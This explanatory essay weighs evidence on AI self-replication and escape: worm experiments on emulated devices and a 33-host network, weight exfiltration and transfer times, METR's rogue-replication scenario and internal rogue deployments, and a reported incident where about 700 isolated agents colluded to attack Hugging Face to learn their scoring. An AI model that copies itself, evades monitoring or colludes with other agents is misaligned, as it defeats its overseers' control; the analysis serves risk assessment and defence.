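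The researchers also tried letting Qwen3.5-9B ask a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, for advice. 华尔街见闻 reports that this didn't help at all, because the small model couldn't work out what to ask. The notes avoided this problem because each new agent received them without having to ask.

### Fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman also tested whether cheap household devices could run a capable model. They bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes, which cost about $55 and have 4 GB of memory each. No single box could hold the model they chose, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, so they divided its layers among the boxes. Each box did its part of the calculation and sent the result to the next.

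The model produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 400-token answer, roughly 300 words, takes 17 minutes. One of the Fudan agents took more than 30 steps to copy itself. If each step required writing 200 tokens, the model on the television boxes would need over four hours to write them all, plus time to read the result of each command.

The researchers set up the boxes themselves, so the experiment is evidence that the hardware is sufficient, but not that an AI could find 15 such boxes, divide itself among them and keep them working together.

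Criminals have already hijacked more than two million devices, many of them television boxes of this kind, in a single network called Kimwolf. 华尔街见闻 also reports the researchers' estimate that two million devices, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The article puts their combined output at 80,000 tokens a second, although at the measured speed it would be about 52,000. Either rate would produce a lot of text, but each copy would still be extremely slow. More copies can try more things at once, but they don't help any one copy finish a long task sooner.

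The alternative is a model small enough to run on one cheap device, but such a model is much less capable. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes an evening's test of a one-billion-parameter model on a small home computer with 4 GB of memory. The model was given three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This is only an anecdote about one old model, but a model that invents a light would probably also invent files and error messages while trying to install itself.

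### What spread in the eight-device test

The most widely reported experiment combined the stages. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers on an isolated network, each running an Android emulator, a program that imitates an Android device. They put a worm on one computer and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials. In the other trial it reached seven, according to 华尔街见闻. It was the only open-weight model in the test that completed every step. With only five trials, the 95% confidence interval for reaching all eight devices is wide, from 28% to 99%.

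GLM-5.2 itself never moved. It was too large for the emulated devices, so it worked from its own server, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). 华尔街见闻 reports that the model it installed on them was again Llama 3.1 8B. Tom's Hardware gives GLM-5.2's size as around 744 billion parameters, more than 90 times the size of the model it installed. With four-bit weights, GLM-5.2 would take up about 400 GB, the combined memory of 100 of the television boxes.

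The worm's harness spread from device to device, and each device could start the next generation. But every generation relied on GLM-5.2 to decide what to do, so switching off GLM-5.2's server would almost certainly have stopped the spread. The copies of Llama could have kept running, but newer and more capable small models had failed to complete the process, so Llama had very little chance of continuing it. The worm combined two of the events described at the start: an AI acting at a distance and an AI starting a different model.

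The test also involved less variety than the one with nine types of hardware. GLM-5.2 had to discover where the devices were and how to run a model on them, but all the devices ran the same emulator, so a method for running a model on one would probably work on the others.

### The critics

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, was one of the study's harshest critics. According to the Dispute Index, he thought the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. His reasons, quoted by Nolan, were that the researchers' own testing software launched the AI programs, the instructions explicitly told them to spread, and access to the target machines was "deliberately left unauthenticated", so the worm didn't need a password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, and even then it had failed to demonstrate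 what its headline claimed.

The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the technology journalist Brandon Vigliarolo made similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and called the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

Zhou and Freeman had already conceded part of this, describing the eight-device result as an upper bound on success in the real world because the devices required no login. Saxton also quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

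Kurtzer is right that the eight-device test did not involve self-replication in the strict sense, since the model that did the copying copied a different model. He is also right that it did not involve hacking, because the model could get into the devices without breaking in. Many real household devices are open in the same way, but the test can't show how many or how easily a worm would find them.

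His objection about agency is weaker. GLM-5.2 was explicitly told to spread, so the test is no evidence that it would tend to spread without being told, but the researchers were measuring whether it could.

The smaller models had the same open access and still failed, so the set-up did not guarantee success. The charge that the researchers engineered the experiment to succeed therefore also goes too far. The set-up removed the need to break in but left the other difficulties. The upper bound applies only to the models and harness tested, and a more capable model could do better on the same devices.

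Criticism of the headline is fairer. It says that AI models may be capable of replicating "without access to a datacenter", but the only open-weight model that completed the process needed data-centre hardware. The argument for the headline depends on three separate results: a small model can set up inference on varied machines, a medium-sized model can run slowly on cheap ones, and a large model can direct the whole process. No model did all three, so the argument also depends on a prediction that small models will soon be able to direct the whole process.

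### A forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, assuming that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer keep improving as quickly as they have in the past. The Dispute Index notes that they called this a rough estimate. They thought that small self-replicating models might be possible soon afterwards.

Some evidence suggests the forecast is plausible. Qwen3.6-27B had already copied itself along Palisade's chain in May, though only between servers with large and very similar GPUs. The most relevant result since October is for a larger model, Z.ai's flagship GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in tests by the security research firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best performance Irregular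 had recorded from an openly available model. This is evidence that large open-weight models are still improving at attacks, but it doesn't settle the forecast, which is about small models installing themselves.

Even if the forecast is right, matching GLM-5.2 would not be enough for a small model to set itself up on cheap devices. At Epoch AI's average for four-bit weights, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 GB. It would fit on many gaming GPUs, but on television boxes it would have to be split across at least five, and in practice probably more, since the researchers used 15 for a slightly smaller model. Each new copy would then need a group of devices that could communicate reliably, whereas GLM-5.2 only had to put a small model on one device at a time.

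A model that fit on one machine would avoid this problem, but it would need to have far fewer than 30 billion parameters. The forecast doesn't include a date by which a model that small could manage the whole process.

### A week on a mixed network

Guan and colleagues tested their worm on a more varied network. They simulated a company's systems with 33 virtual machines running Linux or Windows, in versions released over about 15 years. Some represented servers and office computers, and others represented IoT devices, which are internet-connected gadgets such as cameras and sensors. The researchers gave the worm no information about the network's layout, the hosts' operating systems or their security weaknesses. It ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre GPU, and they had not trained the model further for the task.

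The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for a week each, with no human help. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took control of 23.1 hosts and started copies of its agent on 20.4. The longest chain of successive copies averaged about five generations and reached seven in two runs. The agent sometimes rewrote its own code after a failure, so the researchers checked the hosts directly rather than relying on its logs.

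The worm took control of 23.1 of the 33 hosts, or 70%. The paper gives the figure as 73.8% of the network because it divides 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses the worm identified. The paper's figure for copies, 61.8%, is a share of all 33 hosts.

A single attempt to take control of a host succeeded only 44% of the time, but the worm did well overall partly because if one copy failed, another could try later. If every attempt had the same independent 44% chance, three attempts on each host would take about 82% of them. The worm had a week and took 70%, which suggests that some hosts were much harder for it than others.

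Windows was one source of difficulty. On Linux, the worm succeeded in 72% of its attempts to turn limited access to a machine into full control. The equivalent step on Windows was one of several categories with success rates between 34% and 49%. Guan and colleagues point out that most of the material on managing Windows in language models' training data assumes a person clicking on windows and menus, which an agent has to translate into typed commands. This is good evidence that general knowledge matters, because the worm started without facts about any host, but its model's training covered some systems better than others.

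### Where the worm's model was

The worm usually copied itself without its model weights. Only five of the 33 hosts counted as having a GPU. The other 28 could run the harness but had to send requests to a model elsewhere. So of the roughly 20 hosts that received a copy in an average run, at least 15 received an agent without its own model.

Even the five GPU hosts did not run the model in the main experiment. The researchers had too few GPUs to run several networks at once, so all copies of the worm used a model served from a shared pool. The week-long runs therefore tested whether the worm could get into varied machines and start its harness there, but not whether it could set up its model.

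A separate test used machines with real GPUs. The worm transferred its files, got the model working and started a new agent in 22 of 32 attempts (69%, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 84%). This is much closer to self-replication than the eight-device test, because the worm installed the same model that was directing it. But both types of GPU in the study came from Nvidia and had plenty of memory, so the hardware that ran the model lacked the variety of the main network.

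If the charity had 33 computers, only five of them with GPUs, an agent that spread this way could act through all 33. But if the charity switched off those five and the agent had no other source of inference, the copies on the other 28 would have no model to generate their instructions.

### Information and reasoning

Earlier studies had generally found small models too weak to replicate or to attack other computers effectively. Guan and colleagues suggest that researchers had misunderstood the reason. They distinguish between information, which a model gets from its training or from the text in front of it, and the ability to reason about it and decide what to do. For example, a small model might work out what is wrong with a website's security but not remember the exact form of a command it needs. A larger model is more likely to have the command stored in its weights.

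If the small model fails because it lacks information, a harness can supply that information. The worm's harness gave the model technical reference material relevant to its situation. The researchers argue that, with this help, a model that fits on one GPU reasons well enough to plan an attack.

The paper's clearest evidence comes from three additional hosts with security flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. The harness could look up published descriptions of these flaws, and the model gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). So an AI can use information that isn't in its weights, and an operator can't assume that an old model will be unable to exploit a new flaw.

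The worm's failures also give the theory some support, because few of them came from choosing a hopeless strategy. In 66% of failed attempts to take control, the model had identified the right weakness and a suitable method but wrote faulty code. In another 25%, it identified the type of weakness but couldn't find exactly where it was.

But besides supplying facts, the harness divided the job into stages, checked that the model had finished one before it started the next, and made it abandon an approach that kept failing. A person would need judgement to do these things. The agents in the Shanghai cluster tests had been bad at noticing that a strategy had failed, and in the worm the researchers gave part of that job to ordinary software. The results show that the model and the harness together can reason well enough, but not that the model can do so alone.

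The tests on new flaws have a similar limitation. For two of the three flaws, the harness supplied a document containing public instructions for using the flaw. The model succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts with these documents. It had to adapt the instructions to a particular machine but did not have to invent the method.

The harness also did much of the copying. The researchers gave it ready-made copying tools because the agent had repeatedly made mistakes when installing its own software on minimal systems. The model intervened when a tool failed, for example because a file was missing or the agent lacked permission to change something.

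The failed experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 shows why it matters whether the model has to select the information itself. Qwen3.5-9B had access to far more knowledge than the worm's harness contained, but had to ask for it, whereas the harness selected relevant material and gave it to the model. Deciding what is relevant is a large part of solving a technical problem, so information and reasoning are harder to separate than the theory suggests.

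### How unfamiliar were the machines?

The tests differ in what the AI had to find out, how much help it had and what it left on the new machine.

| Test | What the AI had to find out | Help it received | What it installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, second container | How to start its own model and harness | Its own working installation to examine | Itself |
| Palisade, longest chain | The target's security flaw and how to install itself | The main steps and a name for the target | Itself |
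| Zhou and Freeman, nine types of hardware | How to run a model on each type | Notes from earlier agents in a related test | A different model of similar size |
| Zhou and Freeman, eight devices | Where the devices were and how to run a model on them | Access without a login | Its harness and a much smaller model |
| Guan and colleagues, 33 hosts | Where the hosts were, what they ran and how to get in | Reference material, ready-made tools and findings from other copies | Its harness, with the model tested separately |

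Researchers have shown fairly convincingly in the laboratory that an AI can set itself up on systems "without detailed knowledge", if that means without facts about the particular target. The 33-host worm began with no such facts and spread to most of a varied network. The Qwen model also succeeded on eight types of hardware, which is hard to explain unless it could adjust to differences as it met them.

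The evidence is weaker if "told nothing" also excludes guidance from the harness, because the worm had a great deal of it. Stronger models should need less guidance, because they know more and make fewer mistakes, but neither study from 2026 measured how much of it could be removed before the copying failed.

This dependence on a harness is a smaller obstacle to an AI spreading than it may seem. The guidance is text and ordinary software, which take up very little space compared with the weights, and an AI can copy them to every new machine. Somebody has to write the guidance only once, and in the test with notes, the agents wrote some of it themselves.

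In every test so far, the models could use their general knowledge. The operating systems were all common, and the models had probably read thousands of pages about them in training. A stricter test would provide no manual and use a system the researchers had invented, so that nothing about it could be in the training data. Most human engineers would struggle with that too.

Such a test would measure an AI's ingenuity better than it would measure how many machines the AI could use, because most computers run one of a few well-documented operating systems. An AI's general knowledge would be inadequate mainly for specialised equipment and the private systems that some companies build for themselves. An agent built on a good open-weight model of 2026 would have a reasonable chance of setting itself up on the charity's donated server if the server ran an ordinary version of Linux on a common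 Nvidia GPU. If the server contained an unusual processor that worked only with the manufacturer's unpublished software, the agent might manage only to identify the processor.

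## What makes a lasting move hard outside the laboratory?

If the charity's agent set itself up on the donated server, the charity would want it there and would pay the electricity bill. An AI that moved without permission would be running on somebody else's machine, and the owner could switch it off at any time. The laboratory tests provide little evidence of how long a copy would last there. Palisade's researchers ended their longest chain while the last copy was still working, and the test of the worm on the 33-host network lasted only a week.

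The obstacles also depend on whether the model's weights are public. Anyone can download the charity's open-weight model, while a closed frontier model would first have to get its weights out of its developer's data centre.

### Closely guarded weights

In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five levels of security, each by the strongest attacker a company at that level could probably keep out. A company can keep out amateurs at level 1 and organised criminals at level 3, but only at level 5 could it withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments.

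AI companies have since described some of their protections. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the company encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them and requires more than one person to approve it. It also runs its models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic's (2026) online policy history includes similar plans from October 2024 to give employees only temporary access to weights, with a colleague's approval.

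An AI agent often works with the permissions of one employee, so requiring a second person's approval for access to a model's weights can keep the agent from reaching them alone. Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who covers AI risk, says a rogue model at Anthropic or OpenAI would need such approval. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, but as of May 2026 he knew of none at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

These descriptions list security measures but don't show how well they work. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below RAND's level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below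 that level. Both articles rely on the same *Financial Times* report, so they don't confirm each other. If the report is right, the companies can keep out most criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government.

RAND's scale ranks human attackers, and it isn't clear where a company's own AI belongs on it. An agent already working inside the company is in much the same position as a dishonest employee. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its security standard at the time did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the misuse it was most worried about was more likely to come from users tricking a model into helping them. The point about few employees may not carry over to AI agents, because a company may run thousands of them.

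Some models are also becoming very capable attackers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model with that ability might be a stronger opponent than the criminals level 3 keeps out. But it would still need somewhere to put an enormous file and a way to move it there without anybody stopping the transfer.

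### Transfers large enough to notice

Transfer time is the size of the weights divided by the connection speed. The table uses the model sizes from earlier sections and a connection of one gigabit per second. The last column is calculated from the hourly GPU prices that Air and colleagues give.

| Model | Weights | Time to send | Rent for one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 GB | 7 minutes | $24 to $48 |
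| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 GB | 16 minutes | $120 to $192 |
| A frontier model with 5 trillion parameters | 5,000 GB | 11 hours | $3,800 to $6,000 |

A data centre may have a connection a hundred times faster, which would cut the 11 hours to less than seven minutes. The size of the weights therefore protects a frontier model only if its developer limits how fast data can leave. With a limit of ten megabits per second, for example, sending 5,000 GB would take 46 days, which would give people time to notice the transfer. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had started to limit the speed of outgoing data.

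Size is a much weaker defence for an open-weight model, because its weights are already public and downloading 54 GB takes minutes. Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who criticised the Palisade study, expected somebody to notice such transfers in a company's network. That seems likely in an office where nobody uses AI models, but less likely in a company whose engineers download them every week.

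### A shortage of suitable machines

Air and colleagues didn't measure how rare suitable machines are, but a machine has to be reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough, and the combination shrinks the supply quickly. If, for example, one reachable machine in 100 had a large enough GPU, and the AI could break into one in 20 of those, only one reachable machine in 2,000 would be suitable. The AI would have to examine many others to find it, and somebody could notice any of these attempts.

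The true figure could be much higher or lower than that. Owners probably protect a server full of expensive GPUs more carefully than a television box. They are also more likely to notice an intruder, because a GPU that costs thousands of dollars is usually in use, and a large model would take up most of its memory.

A frontier model could move to far fewer places, because most of the data centres that could run one belong to AI companies, cloud companies and large research centres. These organisations keep records of who uses their machines, partly because they have to bill those users.

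### The cost of staying in operation

An AI that couldn't find a suitable machine to take over might rent one, as the charity does. It would then need a steady income. At the prices in the table, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B would have to earn $24 to $48 a day, which many people earn in a few hours. A frontier model would need more than a million dollars a year.

Current AI agents are bad at earning money on their own. Wiblin describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and an instruction to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs. Four runs are few, and four days is a short time to start a business, but the result is a useful caveat to RepliBench, where the best models did well at tasks such as buying computing power. Buying computing power is much easier than earning the money for it, and an AI that can't earn will stop running when its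 money runs out.

The AI would pay nothing to use a machine it had broken into, but the owner would still pay for the electricity or rental. An unexplained bill is one of the more reliable ways for an owner who knows nothing about AI to discover that something is wrong.

### METR's rogue replication scenario

In November 2024 METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, an analysis of whether these obstacles would stop a large population of AIs that no human controls. In outline, the scenario has five steps:

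1. The weights of a capable model spread beyond its developer, for example because the developer releases them or somebody steals them.
2. Somebody starts agents that no person directs, or agents get out of a person's control.
3. The agents earn or steal money and use it to obtain computing power.
4. They run more copies, which obtain more money and computing power.
5. The population survives attempts to shut it down and grows large enough to do serious harm.

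This scenario is easier to reach than one in which the AI must first steal its own weights, because a person can do that step for it.

METR found no decisive barrier to such a population. As a possible source of income, it gave the example of business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to get a company to pay them. With 5% of that market, the AIs would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR thought the AIs could obtain enough GPUs without large data centres or legal status, and that their population could grow to the equivalent of thousands or millions of human workers.

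At these rental prices, $200 million a year would pay for roughly 11,000 to 23,000 A100s, each running a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, but only about 90 to 145 copies of a model with five trillion parameters. Thousands of copies of a small model therefore look affordable, if the AIs can earn that much. The 5% share was an assumption, and nobody has shown that an AI could win it from criminals who already use AI.

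METR also asked specialists how well governments could shut down the population. It concluded that AIs that were good at hiding could probably conceal most of their machines from Western authorities.

But authorities would not have to find every copy at once to make the population shrink. What matters is how many new copies each one makes before somebody shuts it down:

new copies per copy = copies made per week × weeks the copy survives.

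If each copy makes more than one new copy on average before defenders find it, the population grows. If the average stays below one, the population eventually dies out. Suppose each copy needs four weeks to find and take over another machine. If copies survive for eight weeks on average, each makes two more, and the population doubles every generation. If defenders find them after two weeks, each makes half a copy on average, and 1,000 copies become 500, then 250. In Palisade's chain, a new copy took less than an hour, but the researchers had supplied the targets. Finding targets could take much longer than copying, which makes it the most important unknown in this calculation.

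Since 2024, models have copied themselves in laboratory tests, an ability that METR's scenario had assumed. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, so the first step in the scenario hardly requires theft. METR has also examined how well real agents could hide and found them worse at it than the scenario requires.

### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

For a frontier model, the obvious exception to the shortage of machines is its own developer's data centre, which has the right hardware and the weights, and where agents already work every day. METR studied this possibility in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they monitored those models.

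METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that internal agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, METR's term for groups of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The agents did not have the means to make these deployments robust enough to survive serious efforts to find and stop them.

Starting a move is fairly easy because agents often inherit the permissions of the employee they work for. Wiblin reports that a METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses. Rein found that an agent might be able to obtain enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of a frontier model. Anthropic was fixing the problems as he found them.

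Keeping the deployment going is much harder. The agents would have to avoid mistakes for weeks while the company's cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring recorded their activity. If somebody became suspicious, these records would all have to be consistent with each other. In tests, agents gave justifications that didn't hold up and took precautions that made them more conspicuous. They could complete nearly all of METR's software tasks, including some that take a professional 10 or 20 hours, but they did little better than chance at telling good plans for avoiding monitoring from bad ones. Rein expected Anthropic to catch a rogue deployment within days, or weeks at most.

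This result is the best available evidence on how long an unauthorised copy would last, but it applies to companies that employ people to look for such copies. A small business with an unused server might take much longer to notice. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR's access had limits, since any company could have withdrawn without METR telling the public, and the companies decided which confidential details METR could publish.

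A rogue deployment of this kind would not be self-exfiltration, because the weights would stay on the company's machines and, by Jan Leike's test, the company would still control the model. However, the company wouldn't know it needed to use that control.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had worked out how to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

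The agents acted on distant machines while their model stayed at OpenAI. The evidence that no weights moved is good but incomplete. METR's main findings do not include any copying of weights, and activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Ending those runs would not have stopped independent copies elsewhere, so the drop is evidence against such copies. However, METR had no record of a small part of the activity, and its investigation did not cover a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

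The incident is still a reason to revisit METR's spring report. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days and reached goals that none could have reached alone, so a judgement based on single agents may underestimate what a group can do. But the agents did not stay hidden. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

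OpenAI then tightened its defences. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation from the internet and new monitoring of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, which is a lot for a company short of GPUs.

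By November, OpenAI was training its models offline and could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Such response times are more useful against a frontier model because its weights take longer to copy. In an hour, a connection of one gigabit per second can carry 450 GB, which is 9% of the weights of a model with five trillion parameters, or eight full copies of Qwen3.6-27B. A fast response only helps if the monitoring detects the activity.

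### How companies rank the ability

AI companies at first treated self-replication as a major warning sign. Anthropic's 2023 policy listed early signs of autonomous replication among the abilities that would require ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds in 2026.

The policies did move in that direction, but the important change came before the second date. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that from October 2024, reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation, not automatically to stricter safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold while it was still working out what the threats were, and had since decided that replication at the level it first had in mind did not require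 ASL-3.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The new thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research, but there is no separate entry for replication, either in that version or in version 3.4, from July 2026. Anthropic's general reason for the rewrite was that one company's restraint does little good if its competitors carry on, so it now separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. That reason isn't specific to replication. An AI that secretly copied itself might still come under the sabotage threshold if it could do lasting damage.

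OpenAI's earlier policy included replication in a tracked category called Model Autonomy. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) moved "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" to a list of research categories, which the company studies but doesn't use to set conditions for releasing a model. OpenAI explained that its account of how replication would lead to severe harm was not yet mature enough.

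OpenAI's definition is also much narrower than those of the researchers who test for replication. The AI must be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, all without using abilities that OpenAI already tracks. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI that spread by hacking would fall mainly under cybersecurity, which remains a tracked category with strict conditions. The change is therefore less drastic than it sounds, but it leaves a gap for an AI that spreads by renting machines.

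Some critics think the companies have moved in the wrong direction. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the 2024 changes, a critic objected that the old policy had aimed at containment, which includes keeping a model from taking its own weights, while the new one dealt only with security against thieves. The critic conceded that the old policy had not really required such containment at ASL-3. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz called defending only against threats that one can describe in detail "doomed", especially for replication. But Fortune (2025) reported that several experts praised OpenAI's new framework for putting more emphasis on replication.

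Mowshowitz's objection is strong because nobody can measure in advance how long a population of copies would last. A company that waits until the harm is well understood may understand it only after an incident. The companies can reasonably reply that being able to copy itself does not alone make a model dangerous. The small models that copied themselves at Fudan in 2024 did no known damage, and a threshold that such models already cross would not help a company decide which new ones need stricter safeguards.

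These policies rank replication by how much harm it might do, and neither company cited difficulty as a reason for the lower ranking, so the ranking isn't evidence that models can't replicate. The ranking may also change. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework includes experimental tiers for loss of control, the highest of which covers a model that can gather resources while people actively try to stop it. In August, OpenAI announced that it would also revise the Preparedness Framework.

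### Large models and small ones

A large model can solve problems on an unfamiliar machine, but very few machines can run it. A small model could run on far more machines, but it makes more mistakes when installing itself and is less able to earn money or stay hidden. Models small enough for a cheap household device can do very little, although they could run almost anywhere.

An AI can move more easily as models need less hardware. Qwen3.6-27B needed half as many GPUs as the older Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and copied itself more often. As small models catch up with older large ones, more existing computers can run a model of a given ability each year.

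Improvements in small models help an AI most with tasks that stay the same. Installing a model on an ordinary Linux server will be about as hard next year as it is now, so a small model that improves will eventually manage it reliably. Breaking in, hiding and earning money are different because the model has to compete with people and other AIs. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. A small model in 2027 might be as capable as a frontier model of 2026, but it would face defenders with the frontier models of 2027.

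That advantage protects only machines whose owners use it. A large company may fix a newly discovered flaw within days, while a television box may never receive an update. Neglected machines matter more as capable models get smaller, because a copy could go unnoticed on them for longest. The charity's old server, if left running after the new one arrived, would be a better place to hide than almost any data centre, provided the model could fit on it.
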